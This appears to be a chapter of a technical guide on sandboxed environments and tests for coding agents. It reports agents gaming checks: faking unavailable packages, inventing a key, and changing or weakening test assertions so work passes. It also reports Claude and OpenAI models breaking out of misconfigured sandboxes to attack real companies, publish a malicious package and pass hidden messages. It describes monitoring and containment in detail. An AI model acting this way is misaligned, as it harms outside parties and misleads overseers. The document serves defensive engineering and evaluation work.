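Several teams have built harnesses for this work, and most report large gains. Zhou and colleagues built SetupX, which uses the snapshots described above, a separate agent that checks the environment, and a database of fixes from earlier projects. On 100 Python projects, SetupX succeeded on 92% and Claude Code on 73%, both using Qwen3.5-Plus. Without the database, SetupX still reached 82%. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 didn't raise SetupX's success rate above 92%.

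However, the grading was part of SetupX. One agent looks for faults in the finished environment, a second checks each reported fault, and the setup passes if none is confirmed. An independent comparison, *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), reversed the order. On 200 Python projects chosen to be difficult, Claude Code had a success rate of 71.5% and SetupX 52.5%. The two comparisons used different projects and definitions of success, so neither result refutes the other. Pan and colleagues also tested their own system, which came first, as SetupX had in its developers' test.

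The gains in Cheng and colleagues' comparison call for similar caution. They used older and cheaper models to see what the harness contributed. With four such models, EnvAgent produced a working container for an average of 43.5 out of 54 projects, against 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code. But the prompt asked those two only to write a Dockerfile, not to build it. They stopped after 23 to 84 seconds on average, while EnvAgent spent between 12 and 43 minutes building, reading errors and trying again. Much of its advantage may come from that loop, which a user could also request from an ordinary agent. With Claude Opus 4, the extra work raised the average cost per project from $0.58 to $10.50.

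Newer models do better but are still unreliable. With GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues' system set up 90.7% of 54 projects across seven language ecosystems in at least one of three attempts. Individual rounds succeeded on 69% to 76% of projects, and only 25 projects worked all three times.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on 136 tasks in which the agent writes or repairs the configuration for running an application, from a single container to a group of connected services. The grader deletes the agent's live environment and rebuilds everything from the configuration files alone. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, solved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved the most. The models averaged 82.0% on tasks that started from a broken configuration and 51.3% on tasks that started from nothing. The two groups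 contain different tasks, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap, but the result is a reason to give the agent an existing configuration if there is one.

These percentages can't go on one scale, because each team had its own idea of success:

| Study | Projects or tasks | Best result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 54 in seven languages | 49 of 54 | The container builds and runs |
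| Pan and colleagues | 200 difficult Python projects | 81.0% | The build succeeds and the project's tests can load |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 Python projects | 92% | A model acting as judge upholds no setup fault |
| Li and colleagues | 54 in seven language ecosystems | 90.7%, best of three | The benchmark's success command passes |
| Ding and colleagues | 136 deployment tasks | 75.0% | The rebuilt system starts, behaves correctly and meets its specification |
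| Wang and colleagues | 51 research projects | 51.0% | An experiment from the paper runs |

### Success signals from weakest to strongest

The differences in the last column also matter to an agent deciding whether its environment is ready. It can stop at any of five signals:

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The install command succeeds | The package manager found and unpacked the packages | They are the wrong packages or versions |
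| Imports work | The packages load | They fail when the program uses them |
| Tests are found | The test files load too | Any of the tests may fail |
| Tests pass | The tested behavior works here | Some tests didn't run, or a fake component made them pass |
| A real workload runs | The main path works on realistic input | Other paths, other data, heavier use |

A successful installation is weak evidence that the environment is right, because the package manager doesn't check what the program needs. Pan and colleagues describe a project whose code imports a module called `docx`. Repo2Run installed the package named `docx`, although the project's manifest listed `python-docx`. Zhou and colleagues compared three setup tools' own success signals, such as an install command ending without an error, with the verdicts of their checking agents. The tools' signals overstated the success rate by 23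 to 52 percentage points.

Part of that gap comes from checking imports without performing them. EnvBench, an early benchmark from 2025, used a program that reads Python code and looks for missing imports. (Cheng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name is a different one.) When Zhou and colleagues examined environments from the EnvBench tool, 90% passed that check, but only 38% passed when their agent imported the main packages inside the container.

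*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) explains that Repo2Run declares an environment ready after running `pytest --collect-only`, which loads the test files and lists the tests without executing them. If the environment prevents a test file from loading, its tests are missing from the list. An agent could therefore find 300 tests, pass them all and never learn that there should have been 400. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues first set an expected test count for each project, using the largest stable count from three separate setups. A team can get its own expected count from a machine where the project already works.

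Passing tests are much better evidence, provided they ran and used real components. Cheng and colleagues warn that a project may silently skip tests when an optional package is missing, so the number of skipped tests is also worth checking.

The agent can also fake the missing part. Matter built four small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. The correct response was to report that the setup was impossible. In all 16 runs without a rule against it, SetupX's agent instead wrote a substitute package that let the tests pass. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt explicitly prohibited it. In a more realistic project that needed a secret key, the agent invented a key and then changed the test's expected value to match.

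Giving the agent another way to finish helped. In a minimal harness that Matter wrote, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem reduced faked packages to zero in 16 runs with two models. The same remedy needed further changes to work in the larger systems. Anyone setting up an agent for this job should at least let it answer that the environment cannot be built.

A real workload is the strongest of the five signals, and it can be small. The AdaLoRA check takes only minutes to load the real model and data, train for a few steps and confirm that the run creates a file that only the paper's new method produces. An easier check would miss many failures. Ding and colleagues check whether the system builds, starts and stays up, responds correctly, and meets the rest of its specification. Of 313 failed attempts, 52 failed to build and 110 failed to start properly or stay up.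 The other 151, nearly half, built and started but were still wrong, so an agent that stopped checking once the service was running would have passed them.

A workload can also succeed because of something on the agent's machine that the target lacks. In one of Ding and colleagues' extra trials, Claude Opus 5 submitted a configuration whose image rebuilt successfully. The grading system then failed to download the image from a registry, a server that stores container images, because the image wasn't there. The task description hadn't mentioned the download. An engineer who directed Claude Sonnet 5 through the same task solved it.

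## Setting the limits of the sandbox

The more closely a sandbox matches the target system, the more damage an agent can do from inside it. Suppose the shop's owner now wants the application to text customers when their orders are ready. A fully realistic sandbox would contain the customers' real phone numbers and a working key for the texting service, so one test run could message every customer. If the owner removes the key and blocks the network, nobody gets a stray text, but the agent can't find out whether the service accepts its requests.

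Most restrictions have a drawback of this kind, though often a small one. Leaving the customers' details out of the copy of the old table, for instance, does not weaken the phone-number test. The best restrictions, like this one, remove a danger without removing anything the check depends on.

### What the sandbox shares with its host

The *host* is the machine a sandbox runs on, and its *kernel* is the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices. Programs access these through *system calls* to the kernel. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its sandbox, so the risk depends on how much of the kernel the agent's commands can reach.

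The lightest approach runs commands directly on the host and uses the kernel to restrict them. On Linux, for example, Landlock limits which files a program can open, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. The agent can use whatever software the host already has, which is convenient, but old packages on the host can affect its test results.

A container separates more from the host, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in between, which runs as an ordinary program, handles the container's system calls and makes only a limited set of requests to the host.

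A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, and the processor isolates it from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, creates small virtual machines that start in about an eighth of a second, partly because it simulates only a few devices.

| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Cost | What it can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, plus any files and programs the rules allow | Almost none, apart from writing the rules | Commands that need forbidden access, such as installing a system package |
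| Container | The kernel | Building and storing images | A different kernel or new kernel modules; Docker itself, without extra privileges |
| gVisor | The hardware and a small part of the kernel | Slower system calls, noticeable when a program opens thousands of small files | Programs that need Linux features gVisor lacks |
| Firecracker | The hardware and the host's virtualization layer | Memory for a second kernel, and a host that permits virtualization | Windows or macOS; usually, work that needs a graphics card |

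Stronger isolation can make a sandbox less realistic or more realistic. gVisor reimplements Linux and leaves parts out, so a program may fail under gVisor but work in the target system. A Firecracker virtual machine can run the same kernel version as the target, while a container has to use the host's kernel.

A container is probably enough for the shop, because the code is the owner's own and neither the database change nor the texts depend on the kernel. A team has reason to use a virtual machine if it runs strangers' code, if its model is good at finding security holes, or if its agent must install a kernel, as in some DeployBench tasks.

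Even a strong type of sandbox must be configured correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of the company's recent internal evaluations. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tools, the review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

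Still, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the problems agents found when OpenAI told them to attack its containment. A virtual machine makes escape harder, but anyone running a very capable model should plan for it to fail.

### Network access

An agent with no network access can't send data out or attack anyone, but it also can't install a missing package or call an outside service. There are several options between that and an open connection:

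| Access | What the agent can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Code whose packages and services are all in the sandbox | Everything else fails, whether or not the code is right |
| Package mirror: a server with copies of approved packages | Whether the project installs and builds | The mirror may have its own connection to the internet |
| Approved addresses | Whether the program works with the listed services | A listed service that accepts uploads can carry data out |
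| Recorded replies | Whether the program handles replies saved earlier | The real service may have changed since |
| Test account | Whether the service accepts the request | The test version may have different limits or permissions |

For the texting feature, the owner could combine several of these. The agent develops against recorded replies, including a few error messages, such as one for an invalid number. Then it makes one request through a test account, with the sandbox allowing connections only to the texting company. This request can show whether the company has changed its message format since the replies were recorded.

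Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, runs benchmark tasks from public projects in a strict harness because the real fixes may be online. The harness blocks network access by default and lets the agent download packages only from listed registries, through a *proxy*, a server that relays permitted requests. Cursor prefers tasks from private projects, partly because agents can then use their tools as they would in real work.

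A package server can give agents a way out of the sandbox. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes a case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service the company used to bring in software packages. Agents that should have been isolated from each other used these files to exchange messages. They also reached the internet through Artifactory, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

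The sandbox needed packages, so blocking the package service would have stopped legitimate work. A safer arrangement is a mirror that the sandbox can read but not write to, and that already holds the approved packages instead of fetching new ones on request.

A sandbox that blocks web traffic still has an open connection if it can ask outside servers to look up internet names. On September 20, an agent in training at OpenAI sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates those names into addresses.

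OpenAI has since stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, explains that the company kept tasks that use the web because models need practice in finding information and operating websites, and without it their training would no longer resemble their later work. OpenAI therefore indexed and stored a large number of web pages, and the models search and browse only those. This preserves much of the realism, but a stored page can't show how a live site would respond to a new order or a changed password.

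### Credentials

A *credential*, such as a password or key, proves that a program has the right to use a service. The agent's credentials should expire soon and permit only what the task requires. The shop's agent should have a test-account key that can text only the owner's phone and expires at the end of the day, so that a leak would lead to only a few unwanted messages to the owner.

It is better still if the agent can use the key but not read it. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to the agent's request before forwarding it. Anthropic asks organizations that run cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models to keep the keys for accessing the model outside the test environment.

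Permissions also affect whether a test result is correct. If the agent tests the phone-number change with an administrator's account, it can add the missing column. But the application's account in production may not have permission to alter tables, in which case the change will fail there. The test should therefore use a copy of the database and an account with the same permissions as the application's.

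Instructions in a prompt can't replace sandbox limits. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data, and notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities. An agent with a credential that can delete backups may delete them by mistake, even if the prompt firmly forbids it.

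### A fresh copy for each attempt

Leftovers from one attempt can make a later attempt appear to pass when it failed. Resetting the sandbox before each attempt removes them.

In the shop's case, this could happen even with a copy of the old table. The agent sees the missing-column error and adds the `phone` column by hand while investigating. Then it edits the application and runs the test again. The test passes, and the agent reports that its edit fixed the problem. But the edit may have done nothing, and the test may have passed only because of the column added by hand, which is still missing in production.

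Processes and caches can have the same effect:

- The agent starts a new version of a web application while the old one is still running. The new version crashes because the old one occupies its network port. The test then contacts the old version, which responds correctly.
- A build fails, but the output of the last successful build is still in its folder. The tests run on that output and pass.
- A test tool saves its results and reruns a test only when the code has changed. Someone changes the database, and the tool reports the saved pass.

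In all three cases, the check really does pass, but it tests something other than the agent's current work. The fix is to start every final check from the saved image, with no running processes or cached results, and to confirm which version of the program it tested.

Containers often keep their databases in separate storage that remains after the container is deleted, so starting a new container may not be enough. Outside services also keep their state. If an earlier attempt created a customer in the texting company's test account, a later attempt may succeed only because that customer exists. The harness has to reset both the database and the test account, or give each attempt its own. Shared caches need similar care, because agents in separate sandboxes began leaving each other messages through OpenAI's package service.

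Downloading packages again after a full reset can take longer than running the test, so it is reasonable for attempts to share a read-only cache. An agent can also keep its working state while it explores, as long as the final check starts in a clean sandbox.

### Memory and time limits

A sandbox also needs limits on memory, processing power and time, or one faulty program could use up all the machine's resources. If these limits are too tight, correct work fails. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command line.

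Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had treated that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so the system killed any container that exceeded it, even during a brief spike in memory. As many as 6% of tasks failed from infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict version to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The results changed in two stages:

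| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| From the strict limit to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| From three times as much to no limit | Fell to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
| Whole range | Fell by 5.3 points | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Larger increases let agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. In one statistical task, some models began by installing several standard data-science packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and needed far less memory.

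The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. The company advises skepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the resource settings are known to match.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points. Anthropic used the same tasks at every setting, so the defects can't account for the whole pattern, but the size of the effect might differ on the corrected tasks.

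Anthropic reports that time limits matter in some configurations, but it did not measure their effect separately. It also reports that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set limits on time, processing power and memory, and gave every task eight hours. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does.

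Benchmarks need fair limits, but when the goal is to check that software will run on a particular system, the limits should match that system. If the target server has 2 GB of memory, the finished application should pass its tests with 2 GB. The agent's compiler and other tools may need much more, so it makes sense to set their limit separately. The harness should also report to the agent when it kills a program for exceeding a limit. Otherwise the agent may start rewriting correct code.

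### Claude models in a sandbox that was open

In the most serious recent failures at Anthropic, the sandbox lacked a restriction that everyone thought it had. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident that the first search had missed and partly changed Anthropic's explanation.

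The four incidents cover seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. All took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products, because the aim was to measure what they could do.

Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew.

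In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It recognized that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and took data from its systems. An internal research model broke into another company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

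In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner was also a kind of sandbox, but it held credentials that were useful outside it. The package obtained these credentials, and Claude used them to get into the company's database.

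In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than misaligned behavior, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on those statements. It showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged more possible harm but mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened in a properly isolated environment.

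Newer models do better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. But 30% is still far too high to rely on a model to notice that its sandbox is open.

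### Testing the boundary from outside

For months, the only evidence that these environments were closed was that people had meant to close them. The models were told this in the prompt and repeated it in their reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads that reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The two affected organizations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed anything either.

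A boundary therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the agent's account or on the configuration file. One simple version uses a server that the team owns:

1. From inside the sandbox, try to contact the server in several ways, including a name lookup.
2. Read the server's own log, and the network's, to see whether anything arrived. An attempt can look like a failure inside the sandbox even though a message got out.
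3. Contact an address that the sandbox is supposed to reach. If this fails too, the test program may be broken, and the earlier failures prove nothing.
4. Try to read a file and use a credential that should be out of reach.
5. Repeat all of this whenever someone changes the image, the harness or the network.

Anthropic's August rules for its evaluation partners require them to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape. This should be done under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should watch each run and end it if the model exceeds them.

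Under the rules, the partner should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a task is impossible, as Opus 4.7 did when it couldn't reach its target. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no access exists. An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open, whereas a false claim may lead the model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

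### OpenAI's containment measures

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the research environment the company rebuilt after the Hugging Face break-in so that one failure could no longer let a model out. According to 日本時事新聞, the company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

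OpenAI isolates the model with three layers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole group of computers blocks access to the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these layers. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models generate. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

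A central system called Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research jobs also stops.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or the system gives the order. In the September incident, monitoring detected the agent's messages within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for hours before OpenAI stopped it. A faster switch wouldn't have shortened the time people took to decide, so the automatic stop matters more. After that incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

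These measures require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing permissions, and paused many jobs until they met the new requirements. A small team with a container and a well-tested codebase doesn't need all of this, but it can follow the same principle that no single mistake should be enough to breach the sandbox.

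Even OpenAI relaxes the isolation before it releases a model. Once the model passes tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, employees use it for real work that requires access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, on filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and on continued monitoring.

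## Choosing tests that separate right from wrong results

An agent that can run its work safely in a realistic environment still needs a way to check whether the result is right. This is usually a *test suite*, a collection of tests that run together. A good suite passes correct work and fails wrong work, but many suites, including ones that professionals wrote and reviewed, fail some correct work or pass some wrong work.

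### What a pass is worth

A test suite has two error rates. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct results that it fails, and the *miss rate* is the share of wrong results that it passes. The probability that a passing result is correct depends on both rates and on how often the agent is right.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results and 800 of them are correct. A test suite passes 95% of the correct results, which is 760, and 40% of the 200 wrong ones, which is 80. Of the 840 results that pass, about 90% are correct.

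In general, if *p* is the share of results that are correct, *a* the share of correct results that pass, and *b* the miss rate, then:

P(correct, given a pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With *p* at 80% and *a* at 95%, the miss rate makes this difference:

| Miss rate | Results that pass | Correct, given a pass | Correct, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 840 | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 780 | 97% | 18% |
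| 100% | 960 | 79% | 100% |

The last row describes tests that are based on the agent's own misunderstanding and pass every wrong result. The user learns almost nothing from a pass, since 80% of the results were correct to begin with, and every failure is a false alarm. The agent that mistook 1900 for a leap year wrote a test like this, with the same mistake in it.

Reducing misses does much more than reducing false alarms to make a pass trustworthy. In the first row, removing all false alarms would raise the chance that a passing result is correct from 90% to only 91%, while halving the miss rate would raise it to 95%. A pass from the same suite is also less trustworthy on harder work. If only half of the agent's results are correct, a result that passes the suite with the 10% miss rate has a 90% chance of being correct, instead of 97%.

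Adding tests helps if they catch mistakes the existing tests miss. If two suites each miss 40% of wrong results independently, together they miss 16%. But if both are based on the same misreading of the task, together they may still miss 40%. How informative a pass is depends on the ratio *a*/*b*, and a ratio of 1 means that a pass carries no information. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the ratio for the checks that agents chose was about 1.2 for Claude Code and 0.9 for Codex.

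Nobody knows these rates exactly for a new task, but a team can estimate them by running its test suite on old changes that later proved right or wrong, or on versions of the program it broke on purpose.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents differ widely in how often they write tests, with little visible connection to how often they succeed. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They began with 3,000 public runs, one attempt by each of six models at every problem. These runs all used a minimal harness whose prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the rest to the model.

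| Model | Wrote a test file | Solved | Printed values per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files to compare |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |

The last column covers what the files contained. An *assertion* compares a value with an expected one and makes the test fail if they differ, while a print statement only displays the value. The five models that wrote enough files to compare produced 44,196 statements that printed something from the running program and 8,796 assertions. Many of these "tests" were closer to experiments, in which the model saw what the code did and then had to decide whether the output looked right. Printing is a sensible way to investigate a bug, but it doesn't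 create a check that would fail if somebody broke the code later.

Depending on the model, 51.5% to 59.7% of the assertions checked for an exact value. This is a strict test, provided the expected value is right.

Chen and colleagues then ran four of the models again with different instructions. They asked the two that wrote the fewest tests to write at least one new test file, and told two frequent writers to write none:

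| Model | New instruction | Tasks where behavior changed as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in problems solved is statistically significant. For Kimi, though, the data fit anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the ban may have done some harm. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 problems that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Much of that could be chance, because each problem was run only once in each condition.

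The study counted only new Python files whose names mark them as tests. An agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or try a few lines of code directly, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in ways these figures leave out. Asking for more new test files apparently isn't enough to get better patches.

Agents did better with the more structured method in *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agent wrote tests before the code, then ran both and revised either one, for up to ten rounds. It had to fill in 455 missing functions in eight Python projects and was graded on the projects' own tests, which it couldn't see. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 90.8%, compared with 84.2% in the minimal harness that Chen and colleagues used. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 61.3% to 78.2%.

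The two harnesses also gave the agent different tools, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues changed only the prompt, on self-contained programming problems, asking for tests first beat the best alternative by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

Yu and colleagues also evaluated the tests by running them against the project's original function. Over the rounds, that correct function passed more of the test suites, and the suites covered more of its lines and caught more deliberately broken versions of it. So the agents were repairing wrong tests as well as wrong code. In ordinary work there is no correct function to compare with. When a test fails, an agent can make it pass by changing either the code or the expected value. Some agents change the expected value to cheat, but an honest agent can also do it if it wrongly believes the test is at fault. A sensible rule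 is that an expected value may change only for a reason outside the code, such as a line in the specification.

### Mocks and weakened assertions

A *mock* replaces a real component during a test and returns prepared answers. Mocks are useful when the real component is slow, expensive or dangerous to call, and they can produce events that are otherwise hard to arrange.

Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, give the example of a function that asks a bank to authorize a payment, making up to three attempts if requests time out. A mock bank times out on the first request and accepts the second. A correct function then stops, but a faulty one sends a third request. Both report that the payment succeeded, so a test that checks only the final answer passes both. An assertion that the function called the bank exactly twice exposes the fault.

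However, a mock can't reveal anything about the real component that its writer didn't know. Suppose the agent writing the shop's text-message feature assumes the texting company accepts phone numbers without a country code. It writes code that sends such numbers, and a mock that returns "sent" for any request. Every test passes, but if the company rejects these numbers, no customer will get a message. For this kind of mistake the miss rate is 100%, and more tests with the same mock won't lower it.

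Agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They identified agents' commits by author names such as Claude or Copilot. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other contributors. Of the commits that changed test files, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those by others.

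Part of that gap comes from the projects that agents happened to work in. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors in the same project. Where agents were very active, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect by the usual statistical standard. Where agents were less active, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. Some of the "other" commits probably contain unlabeled AI-written code. The study also identified mocks by words like "mock", "stub" and "fake", and did not judge whether each one was appropriate. It supports only the claim that agents use mocks somewhat more than people do.

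To test how well models and agents write mocks, Ning and colleagues took 165 test suites from Java and Python projects, removed everything to do with mocks, and asked six models and three agents to put it back. All three agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To see how much the restored tests could detect, the researchers made *mutants*, copies of the program with one deliberate fault each, such as calling a component twice, leaving a call out, passing the wrong value, swapping two calls or making a call that should never happen. They kept the mutants that the original assertions about mocks had caught.

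| DeepSeek-V4-Pro used | Java tests that pass | Java mutants caught | Python tests that pass | Python mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, in a single attempt | 44% | 69% | 87% | 98% |
| In Claude Code | 71% | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| In mini-SWE-agent | 89% | 64% | 96% | 70% |
| In OpenCode | 83% | 60% | 83% | 82% |

In Java, far more tests passed when the agents could run and repair them. The tests were no better at catching faults, though, and in Python they caught fewer. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the mutant figures include only passing suites, and those suites differ from row to row. In Java especially, the agents may have got harder suites working where the model alone failed.

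Repairing a failing test can weaken it, as happened in a project called Zipkin. The original test required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a database's version. Claude Code wrote an assertion that expected one call, and when the test failed, it changed the assertion to "at least once". The test then passed, but it would also pass if the program made fifty calls. In another project, MyBatis, the original test required that the program never call a function named `wasNull`. The restored test left this check out, so a mutant that made the forbidden call passed.

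Ning and colleagues classified the agents' mistakes and found faulty or missing assertions about mocks in 67% of the Java cases and 82% of the Python cases. With ten minutes per suite instead of five, the agents got more tests to pass, but their assertions didn't match the originals any better.

The original tests may also be too strict. The strict Zipkin test would reject a program that makes one call and remembers the answer, though it might be just as good as one that makes two. Whether an exact count matters depends on the call. An extra version lookup probably does no harm, while an extra payment request might charge someone twice.

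The recorded replies are safer for the shop than replies the agent invents, and the one request through the texting company's test account could expose the missing country code. A reviewer should also look closely at any change that loosens an assertion, particularly if the test had just failed.

### Tests that reject correct work

The best-documented false alarms come from SWE-bench Verified. Each problem has two kinds of tests, both hidden from the agent: tests for the bug, and *regression tests*, which check that the fix has broken nothing else.

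OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they insisted on details of the solution that the description didn't ask for.
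- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide: they checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

One problem asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before the tests start. Another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug in a function that finds roots. The developers fixed three bugs in the same change and the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

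The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 weren't audited. Choosing problems this way also made the audit a search for false alarms, meaning tests that reject correct patches. Tests that accept wrong patches make a problem look easy, so problems with that flaw would mostly have been left out of the sample.

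These defects also matter for the study of agents' own tests, because Chen and colleagues graded their runs on the same 500 problems. If the grading tests for some problems reject correct patches, those problems can't show a benefit from better testing by the agent.

Passing an over-narrow test can also be a sign of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

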